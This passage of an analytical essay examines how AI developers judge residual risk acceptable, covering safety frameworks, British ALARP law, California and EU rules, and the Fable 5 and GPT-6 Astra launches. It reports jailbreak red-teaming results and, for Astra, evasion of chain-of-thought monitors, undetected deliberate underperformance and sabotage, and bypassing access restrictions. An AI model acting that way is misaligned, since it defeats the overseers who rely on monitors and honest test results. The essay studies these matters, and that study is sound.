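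Other scores are comparisons. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* says the January 2026 system had the "lowest successful attack rate" of any approach the company had tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra lists many of the model's scores next to its predecessor's. These comparisons show whether safeguards are improving, but not whether the product is good enough.

Companies also publish counts from real use. Anthropic (2026) reported that it banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material, and 12,614 of them concerned files that matched known material. Neither figure measures prevalence, the share of all use that breaks the rules. A higher count could mean more abuse, more customers or better detection, so setting a maximum or minimum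 would make little sense.

Developers also lack an agreed framework for describing how serious a jailbreak is, as Anthropic noted when it published its draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. Without one, a trivial jailbreak could count the same as a disastrous one toward a limit of five a year.

Anthropic sets numerical thresholds for some tests of its models' capabilities. One group of six tests measures how well a model analyzes and engineers pathogens on a computer, and each test has a lower and an upper threshold. According to the February 2026 report, Claude Opus 4.6 passed the lower threshold on all six and the upper threshold on three. Anthropic still judged that the model couldn't give substantial help with new kinds of biological weapon. It treats these tests as general indications of risk, so crossing a threshold did not commit it to any particular decision.

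## Deciding that the remaining risk is acceptable

A developer without a numerical limit on risk needs a rule for when to stop adding safeguards and release the product. The published rules combine a standard expressed in words, such as "sufficiently minimized", with a procedure for deciding whether a product meets it.

### OpenAI's standard and who applies it

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework deals with "severe harm", meaning that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. It sets two capability thresholds: a High model could significantly increase an existing danger, for example by helping novices make known biological weapons, and a Critical model could create an unprecedented danger. OpenAI may release a High model only with "robust and effective safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk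 of severe harm". A Critical model needs sufficient safeguards during development as well as at release.

OpenAI doesn't define how small a risk has to be to be acceptable. When it announced this version in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice, but most of them concern procedure. Staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the ways severe harm could happen, matches each with safeguards, and assesses how well the safeguards work and what risk remains. They also choose an "efficacy threshold", or minimum level of performance, for each safeguard. The framework doesn't give these thresholds, so readers can't tell how demanding they are.

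The Safety Advisory Group reviews the report. It can ask for more testing, call for stronger safeguards or a more limited release, or recommend release if it is "confident" that the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's CEO, or someone the CEO designates, then makes the decision, which includes "accepting any residual risks".

The leadership also appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who has the final say within the group. The leadership can decide without the group, so the group can't block a release by withholding its recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. The board is therefore the only body in this process that can overrule the CEO, and it may have to act quickly, because a release is harder to reverse than to prevent.

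For a Critical model, the April 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework contained no such standard, and OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached the Critical threshold. In August 2026, with Astra close to that threshold, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced an approach that would extend beyond the current framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

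Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that safeguards for a model with Astra's cybersecurity abilities must robustly prevent attackers from using the model against well-protected systems, and must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes by itself. In the same post, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. It may have settled the requirements internally much earlier, but a standard is more convincing if the developer publishes it before announcing that its safeguards meet it.

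OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Ideally this would be a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody has dealt with before.

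By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases alongside the reviews it conducts before internal use and public release. According to a Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the reviews assess both the model and its safeguards. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model, because it doesn't yet trust the model's training alone to prevent harm. After public release, it relies more on that training, on classifiers, and on investigating suspicious users. The Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at each stage. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI can stop training or withhold the model.

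Safety cases should make these decisions easier to criticize, since a reviewer can look for the weakest step in a written argument. But if the conclusion is that the risk is "sufficiently minimized", the reviewer still has to decide what that means.

### The rules at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy left similar room for judgment in May 2025. To release a model under ASL-3, the company had to make it robust to persistent attempts at misuse. Anthropic took "robust" to require significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm, not complete protection. No known safeguard stops all persistent attackers, so a literal reading would have ruled out every release. Anthropic's interpretation left the company itself to decide which paths were likely and which obstacles were significant.

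A developer can also change its rules shortly before it has to follow them. On May 14, 2025, about a week before activating ASL-3, Anthropic amended a footnote so that its standard for protecting model weights no longer covered sophisticated insiders (Anthropic, 2026). The company called the revision minor but published it, so outsiders could object.

Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026, and by May it had reached version 3.3. The company now publishes Risk Reports, which it says "quantify risk across all our deployed models", though many of their conclusions are verbal ratings such as "very low". Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause development even when the policy doesn't require it. That leaves the choice with the company, whereas OpenAI's rule for Critical models at least specifies when development has to stop.

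Another April revision lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and they elect some of its directors. Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers, which makes it harder for the company to pick friendly ones. The revision doesn't give the reviewers or the Trust a veto over a release.

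Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels" much as the other companies use thresholds. When a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case for its safeguards, and a corporate governance body has to find the case adequate before general release. As in OpenAI's procedure, the company itself decides how much risk is acceptable.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares many developers' policies. The shared elements include conditions for halting development, plans for internal and external oversight, and a process for updating the policy. A policy can have all of these without revealing how much risk the company would accept.

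### Whether the risk is low in absolute terms

A developer can defend accepting the remaining risk on four grounds: that it is low in absolute terms, that rivals' products already create it, that the benefits outweigh it, or that reducing it further would be too burdensome. A developer may use several of these arguments, but each needs different evidence.

The claim that the remaining risk is low in absolute terms is easiest to defend when the model can't do much harm. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models had so far been safe in the areas it tracks because they weren't capable enough to pose severe risks, even without safeguards. In that situation, a filter error matters little. Once a model crosses a capability threshold, the claim depends on the safeguards, and the developer needs to know how often they fail and how much harm follows.

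Published estimates of that harm have ranges that span a factor of a hundred or more, so a developer can rarely show by calculation that the risk is low. It can show that an attacker would need many answers over several months and that its safeguards would probably interrupt the attacker's work. This is reasonable evidence that the risk is lower than it would otherwise be. Whether it is low enough depends on the number of attackers and the damage they could do, the two factors developers know least about.

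Small risks also accumulate. If a company accepts a one in 1,000 annual chance of catastrophe for each of 20 products, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is about 2%. A committee that judged each product separately could approve all 20 without considering the combined risk. Anthropic's Risk Reports avoid this problem within the company by covering all its models together, but nobody has an equivalent process for the whole industry.

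The decision also depends on how the developer defines harm. OpenAI's framework covers only harms that have thousands of victims or do enormous economic damage, so a finding that these risks are sufficiently minimized doesn't apply to an attack that kills 200 people. OpenAI has other rules for less severe harms.

### Whether rivals' products make the risk irrelevant

The argument from marginal risk is that a safeguard protects nobody if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. If anyone can download an equally capable model without safeguards, a strict filter on a commercial product will mainly inconvenience its honest users.

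The marginal risk argument can go wrong when several companies use it. Suppose five companies sell equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, and attackers use them to kill 200 people a year. If one company withdrew its model, the attackers would switch to the other four, and the number of deaths would stay the same. Each company could truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, although together they are responsible for all 200 deaths.

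A developer can avoid this with a fixed baseline like the one Anthropic used in 2025. OpenAI uses one for its biological threshold. It measures the help a model gives a novice beyond the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release in 2026 can't move a model below the threshold. But when OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' models and the public evidence about their safeguards. Rivals' releases can therefore lead the group to accept weaker safeguards as sufficient.

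OpenAI also has a clause for cases where a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust its own requirements in that area of capability, on three conditions. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, and it must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. OpenAI says the last condition is meant "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

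Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attackers and a rival's stop 50%. The last condition by itself would let OpenAI drop to 51%. If a third company then released a similar model that stopped 20% of attackers, OpenAI could drop to 21%. Only the condition about overall risk limits how far OpenAI can weaken its safeguards, and the word "meaningfully" allows a series of reductions that each look small. The clause also doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival improves.

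The clause does prevent OpenAI from becoming the least protective company, because its safeguards must always be stronger than those of at least one other developer. If every developer followed the same rule, safeguards could fall only to the level of the company that had triggered it, unless that company weakened its own further. The clause also requires OpenAI to announce a change that a company under pressure might otherwise make quietly. It should therefore keep OpenAI from being the first to weaken safeguards, but it allows OpenAI to weaken its own after a competitor does.

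The clause would be hard to apply honestly. OpenAI would have to compare two companies' safeguards, and researchers have no common unit for measuring their strength. It would also have to compare what attackers gain from each model. FAR.AI found that xAI's Grok 4.5 was far cheaper to break than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but an attacker might still prefer Sol if it gave better answers. A developer therefore can't show that weakening its own safeguards would be harmless just by showing that a rival's are weak.

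Google DeepMind has expressed the same concern about acting alone. In the February 2025 version of its framework, the company warned that some protections do much less good if other developers don't adopt them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether they did. That reasoning holds for some measures, but it also gives each company a reason to wait for the others.

Companies could reduce competitive pressure by agreeing on common rules. In a proposal of November 30, 2026, OpenAI argued that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors, and called for shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show adequate safeguards before continuing. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company specified neither the first threshold nor the evidence a developer would need to pass it. Until someone specifies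 both, the proposal doesn't prevent developers from pushing each other to accept more risk.

### Whether the benefits outweigh the risk

Under OpenAI's framework, an advisory group judges safeguards by considering the model's capability, the associated risks, the safeguards themselves and the baseline from other deployments. Benefits are not among these factors. Yet when OpenAI describes its general approach, it says it balances developing capabilities against reducing risk, with the framework "guiding hard tradeoffs". The leadership can presumably weigh benefits when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk, but the framework gives no method for doing so.

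The argument has some merit. A model that finds security flaws helps people fix them, and delaying its release leaves those flaws unfixed for longer. Some of the risk also comes from the abilities that make the model useful, so no safeguard could remove all the risk without removing some of the benefit.

Developers usually have options between releasing a model to everyone and releasing it to no one. Suppose that 1,000 vetted organizations would account for 90% of a model's benefit to cyber defense. Releasing its full abilities to the general public would add only the other 10%, along with nearly all the risk of misuse. The developer should weigh that added risk against the 10% rather than the total benefit. OpenAI seems to accept this reasoning for the most dangerous abilities, since it runs restricted programs for cybersecurity.

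The type of harm also affects how much weight the benefits should get. OpenAI's framework tracks only severe harms that would be immediate or could not feasibly be remedied, so what the company learns from a release is a weak reason to accept those risks.

### Whether further protection would cost too much

British safety law has a well-tested rule for deciding when to stop reducing a risk. Employers must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment about a miner's death, an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The employer has to show that disproportion, so uncertainty favors taking the precaution.

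The rule that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) normally works together with an upper limit. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a risk of death above about one in 10,000 per year as intolerable for members of the public, unless there are exceptional reasons, and a risk below about one in a million as broadly acceptable. ALARP applies mainly to risks between these two figures. A company can't keep running a plant whose risk is above the upper limit merely because making it safer would be expensive.

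OpenAI's framework has no rule of this kind. In the closest passage, the framework asks the advisory group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", provided that they still reduce the risk of severe harm. This also takes the burden of precautions into account, but under ALARP, the company must justify every worthwhile precaution it leaves out.

ALARP could settle some decisions even when nobody knows the size of the risk. In the earlier invented example, the best guess was that attackers killed 200 people a year, with a range of 6 to 6,700. A safeguard that halved the number of successful attackers would save 100 lives a year on the best guess, with a range of 3 to 3,350. If a regulator valued each life at $10 million, the safeguard would be worth between $30 million and $33.5 billion a year. A developer that could install it for $5 million should do so whichever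 estimate is right. If it cost $5 billion, the decision would depend on which estimate was right.

The cost of a safeguard can also fall quickly, as it did with Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Under ALARP, a company that had left classifiers off its weaker models because of the expense would have to reconsider once the cost fell. Low risk alone would not justify leaving them off. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic would need to show that the burden of adding real-time classifiers, including false alarms and engineers' time, was grossly disproportionate to the small risk they would remove.

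Developers do sometimes accept large burdens to reduce risk. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its expanded monitoring of models during research used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. It also paused some training for two weeks, which it said greatly set back its research. Accepting such burdens shows that a company takes a risk seriously, but ALARP would require it to compare the burden of the next precaution with the risk that precaution would remove.

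### Objections to developers judging their own risk

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI, says developers' frameworks imply unreasonable confidence. A rule that allows release once a risk is sufficiently minimized works only if someone can tell when that has happened. If the tests are unreliable, a company can follow its rules carefully and still release something disastrous.

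Developers' own statements give this objection some support. Anthropic once had a policy of testing models with a safety buffer, so that it would have warning if a model with six times as much effective computing power could be dangerous. In 2024 it admitted that its methods couldn't produce such predictions with confidence and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

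Developers can reply that they allow for this uncertainty. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to satisfy regulators, treats the result of a single capability test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may find better ways to draw out its abilities. OpenAI also applies stronger safeguards when it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. This is a good answer for capability tests, where doubt leads to more protection, but a weaker one for the safeguards themselves. A developer that has already applied its strongest protections and still has doubts can only delay, restrict or cancel the release. The frameworks permit all three, but each loses the company money.

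Another objection is that the people who accept the risk profit from doing so, while many of those who bear it never agreed to it. An epidemic could spread to people who have never used a chatbot, and they have no say in whether OpenAI's CEO accepts a residual risk on everyone's behalf.

Like AI developers, many industries impose risks on bystanders, such as people who live near an airport and haven't consented to every flight. But aviation regulators set the safety targets, and an airline can't approve its own aircraft just because it considers the risk acceptable. OpenAI's board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust exist partly to represent interests other than profit. They may improve decisions about risk, but the public didn't choose their members and can't remove them.

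A stronger reply is that withholding a model also affects people who weren't asked, such as the patients of a hospital whose software stays vulnerable for longer. This is a reason to count the risks of delay alongside the risks of release, but it doesn't justify leaving that judgment to a company with a financial interest in the answer.

Outside reviewers can check whether a company's evidence supports its conclusion. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and found that the section on automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. The conclusion may still be correct, but a company that bases its decisions on written arguments needs those arguments to be sound, especially where it admits that its judgments are subjective.

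Some readers of Anthropic's policy found its threshold on the same subject ambiguous. The threshold concerned AI that would compress two years of progress into one, which could mean doubling the rate at which AI systems improve or only doubling researchers' productivity. The second is a lower bar if progress also depends on computing power. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of improvement. Both episodes suggest that outside scrutiny works when a company publishes enough of its reasoning, although a review published after a release can improve only later decisions.

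### What the law requires

The European Union and California both regulate how developers decide that a risk is acceptable, but neither sets the acceptable level. According to CIO Dive, the California law requires developers to disclose how they manage risk, and the EU's code makes them responsible for reducing it and documenting their models for EU officials.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the binding duties in the EU AI Act. For each major type of risk, signatories define "risk tiers", or levels of dangerous capability. They must explain how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and add a safety margin for uncertainty. If the risk isn't acceptable, they must not go ahead. They send the EU's AI Office a report justifying each decision to proceed, and publish summaries when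 needed to reduce the risk.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels" unless further measures "sufficiently minimize risk". OpenAI must also record why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions could make that justification fail. Listing those conditions is useful because the company then knows in advance what should make it reconsider. But the framework defines its risk tiers by what a model can do, and it doesn't specify the level of residual risk at which a release becomes unacceptable.

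Some of the tiers are also unfinished. The document covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and gives no tiers for it. It argues that monitoring after release may deal with this risk better than testing beforehand. That may be right, but OpenAI therefore accepts the risk of manipulation with less evidence than it requires for the risk of biological weapons.

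California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a framework that describes how they identify capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, how they reduce the risk, and how they review whether their measures are adequate when they decide to deploy a model. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about these risks, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

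California's law covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does. Its definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI uses those figures in the document it wrote for regulators, but keeps a threshold of thousands of victims in its own framework. An attack that killed 200 people would meet the threshold in the regulatory document but not the one in the framework.

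SB 53 makes a company's previously voluntary promises enforceable. It also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a regulator can more easily prove a breach of "we will fix every public universal jailbreak within a week" than a breach of "we will sufficiently minimize the risk". A law could remove that incentive by requiring every developer to publish specific limits, even if developers chose the limits themselves.

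## What the public record of model launches shows

Actual launches are better evidence than developers' rules of how much a safeguard's reliability counts in practice, because the rules leave so much to judgment. For Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra in 2026, the developers published enough for readers to compare what they knew about their safeguards with what they decided.

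### Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model was dangerous. The results of its planning trials were ambiguous, since the model greatly improved people's plans for acquiring a biological weapon but every plan still contained critical failures. Anthropic assumed the worse case and released the model with the stronger ASL-3 protections instead of waiting for its tests to give a clear answer.

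Anthropic knew these protections would sometimes fail, since its classifiers had missed a small share of attacks in testing. But it published no miss rate above which it would have delayed Opus 4, so outsiders can't tell how many more misses it would have accepted. The classifiers' reliability also mattered less because Anthropic suspected, but wasn't sure, that Opus 4 could help a novice build a weapon. If it couldn't, a missed attack would do little harm.

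The worst known failure of these classifiers was the eleven-month contractor gap, which began in the month of the launch and was unrelated to their miss rate.

### What Anthropic knew when it launched Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners who defend important software. Fable 5 is for the general public and has extra classifiers. In Anthropic's apps, these classifiers pass risky requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

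As with Opus 4, doubts about what the model could do led to more protection. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two versions, the company's rules placed the model in the lower of two risk tiers for cyberattacks, but Anthropic added safeguards anyway because the test results were so strong. Without safeguards, the model wrote a working exploit for flaws in the Firefox browser in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. (The test left out some of the browser's defenses.)

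In biology, Anthropic judged that the model fell just short of the company's threshold for helping experts develop new kinds of weapon, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. In one exercise, six biologists, each paired with an AI expert, had 16 hours to design a defense against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three pairs without a plant disease specialist did better than all three pairs with one. Anthropic therefore gave Fable 5 a new classifier that restricts advanced biology research. It rated the remaining risk from new weapons as low, but higher than for any previous model. It also thought a determined, well-funded state could have a significant chance of getting the model's full biological abilities, for example by stealing its weights.

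Anthropic and outside testers then attacked the cybersecurity safeguards. The system card gives these results.

| Attacker | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | A few hours | Answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws |
| AISI, continued | About two more days | Some multi-step attacks, but no reliable way to complete a long one |
| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks that each worked on one task, none universal |
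| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed, against 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |
| Trajectory Labs, a testing firm | About five days adapting one method and five on another | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |

The bug bounties' reassuring results came from participants who had less freedom than a paying customer. They could not automate their attacks through Anthropic's programming interface or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Those in the public bounty, like Trajectory Labs, attacked Opus 4.8 protected by similar safeguards, because few people had access to Fable 5 itself. AISI tested the final safeguards with manual and automated methods and found a jailbreak within hours. It sought single answers, which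 are easier to get than the completed tasks the bounty required, so the two results aren't directly comparable. AISI also warned that how long its jailbreaks took doesn't show how robust Fable 5 is relative to other models, because it had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks.

The classifiers may also stop an attack only after the model has done part of the work. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into exploits. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts on this test, but after an average of 27 turns.

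The closest thing to a pass mark in the system card is Anthropic's expectation that the classifiers would "hold up for several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". Whether they did depends on what counts as breaking them. AISI got some harmful help from the model within hours, and more after two days, but it had not reliably completed a long attack. It was still working on that when Anthropic released Fable 5, so Anthropic did not know at launch whether the safeguards would survive several days of AISI's best attack.

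Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* quotes the company's judgment that the safeguards were "robust enough for a general release". Their reliability affected how Anthropic launched the model. In the month before the release, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem. It also concentrated on catching harmful requests "in order to launch Fable more quickly", and left reducing false alarms for later. The wide safety margin was thus partly a way to avoid a delay, and legitimate users had to put up with more false alarms as a result. At launch, the safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

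Anthropic added a classifier to stop people from using Fable 5 to build rival frontier models, but at first the restriction was not visible to users. After complaints, the company apologized and told Fortune (2026) that "we made the wrong tradeoff." By June 11, two days after the launch, it had changed the safeguard to switch openly to an Opus model. Customers notice and complain about safeguards that block too much, but someone who gets a harmful answer has no reason to report it. User complaints therefore push a developer mostly towards fewer restrictions.

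### Why Anthropic withdrew Fable 5

The pressure in the other direction came first from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and then from the US government. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's CEO, Andy Jassy, mentioned the workaround on a call with White House officials about something else, and later that day he described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

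The next day, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic now needed approval before it could give either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone that evening. This was the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

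The jailbreak seems to have been modest. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as essentially asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the demonstration. Anthropic's later scale for rating jailbreaks gives the lowest score to those that add nothing to attackers' existing tools.

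Anthropic also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), she called the government's response "way out of line" with the report, because the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders normally ask.

Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities. One told Axios that the government did not see other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the standard set by Mythos. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models. A weakness in this defense is that a jailbreak with ordinary results in one test may produce more for other users if the underlying model is unusually capable. Anthropic's published comparison covers the flaws in Amazon's report, and other models' success on those flaws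 doesn't show what the same technique would find in different software.

The jailbreak may also have prompted the controls without being the main reason for them. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had also quarreled with Anthropic over military uses of its models and over which organizations could use an earlier Mythos model. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times about the planned release and that the government had not objected.

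The two sides disagree about what happened on the final day. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, and offered no details of the threat. An administration official said the government had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, said Anthropic could have avoided the controls by fixing the problem or pausing access, but that "they were overly confident".

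Anthropic argued that no company could release a new frontier model if finding a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a product. That is probably right, since AISI has broken every system it has tested. But the government never said this was its standard, and according to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers that Congress had not designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

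### What changed before Fable 5 returned

On June 26 the government let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Customers got Fable 5 back on July 1, nearly three weeks after losing it. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

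The main technical change was a new classifier that Anthropic trained to recognize the behavior in Amazon's report. It blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The 99% figure doesn't measure how well Fable 5 resists other attacks. According to press accounts, officials had insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, and Anthropic did not provide those.

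This classifier alone does not seem enough to justify the government's change of mind. If Anthropic was right that the technique gave attackers nothing new, blocking it removed little risk and made the model less useful to defenders. If the government was right that a model this capable was too dangerous to leave with such a weakness, fixing one weakness should not have been enough. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the safeguards were already strong when the government forced the model offline.

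Anthropic's other promises may have mattered more. It offered designated government partners access to important new models and their safeguards before release, so they could test both. It also promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, provide computing power for government research, and have a team watch for jailbreak reports around the clock. These commitments make the government less likely to first hear about a jailbreak from another company's CEO, though they do little to prevent one.

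Anthropic has since made the classifiers more accurate. It widened the safety margin for a later version, Fable 5.1, because the model was better at cybersecurity, but reported fewer unintended blocks than Fable 5 had at launch. More work could therefore have prevented some of the false alarms in June, which supports the view that users got more false alarms in exchange for an earlier release.

### GPT-6 Astra

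OpenAI's decision about Astra also began with an ability the company could not rule out. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), posted on August 7, says the company concluded the night before that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing.

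By September 1, OpenAI had firmer evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, but it might have seen the benchmark's flaws during training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running it. OpenAI then classified Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

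Irregular, an outside firm, found a similar jump in ability. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on challenges that use real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 15% to 30% on medium challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges. These results support OpenAI's classification, but the challenges didn't test Astra's safeguards.

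OpenAI's headline figure for the safeguards came from its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, which target the model alone. Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that difference probably comes from the choice of prompts. OpenAI explains in its system card that AI attackers wrote the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests to beat earlier GPT models, so low scores for those models were expected.

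There is also evidence that the improvement is real. An attacker that OpenAI had not used to train Astra wrote half of the prompts in each of the fixed tests. Astra also did better than earlier models on OpenAI's harder test, in which attackers adapt to the model's answers over several turns and the model succeeds only if it withstands every attempt.

Critical models also need safeguards against harmful actions they take without any attacker involved. After the incident involving Hugging Face, OpenAI gave its models extremely difficult hacking exercises and planted an easier, off-limits target in the surrounding test system. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that target 55.4% of the time and Astra never did, with production safeguards off in both cases. In another test, when Astra met a warning or an access restriction during office work, it looked for a way around it in 19% of cases, down from 64%. Six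 days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that a test without failures doesn't show that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

One safeguard, chain-of-thought monitoring, had become weaker. OpenAI's monitors read the text a model writes while working through a problem, to catch it planning something it shouldn't. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over this text than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to avoid detection, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors detecting it, and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding messages in innocent-looking text.

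OpenAI gave two main reasons why this should not prevent release. The failures occurred mostly when testers had instructed the model to evade the monitors, and other tests found Astra less inclined than its predecessor to break restrictions. Some of those other tests also rely on the chain of thought, which weakens the second reason. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehavior. OpenAI based those flags on the chain of thought, so a model that wrote less incriminating text could get fewer flags without behaving any better. The test with the planted target is more convincing because it counts what the model did.

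Capability tests are also less reliable when a model can hide its abilities. This mattered little for Astra's cybersecurity rating, which was already at the top level, but could matter in areas where OpenAI rated the model lower.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, four weeks after it first suspected that the model was Critical. Safeguards affected the decision, since OpenAI delayed parts of the work to strengthen its safeguards and initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It also accepted more false alarms, telling customers that the launch safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately intended. When the new monitoring system interrupts a task, for example, a ChatGPT user may have to review the action, while a task running through OpenAI's API stops.

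It is less clear how good the safeguards had to be. When OpenAI announced on September 1 that they were sufficient, it was still running a new round of red-teaming. The company may have had enough evidence by then, but it did not publish what result would have changed its conclusion.

### Restricted and withheld models

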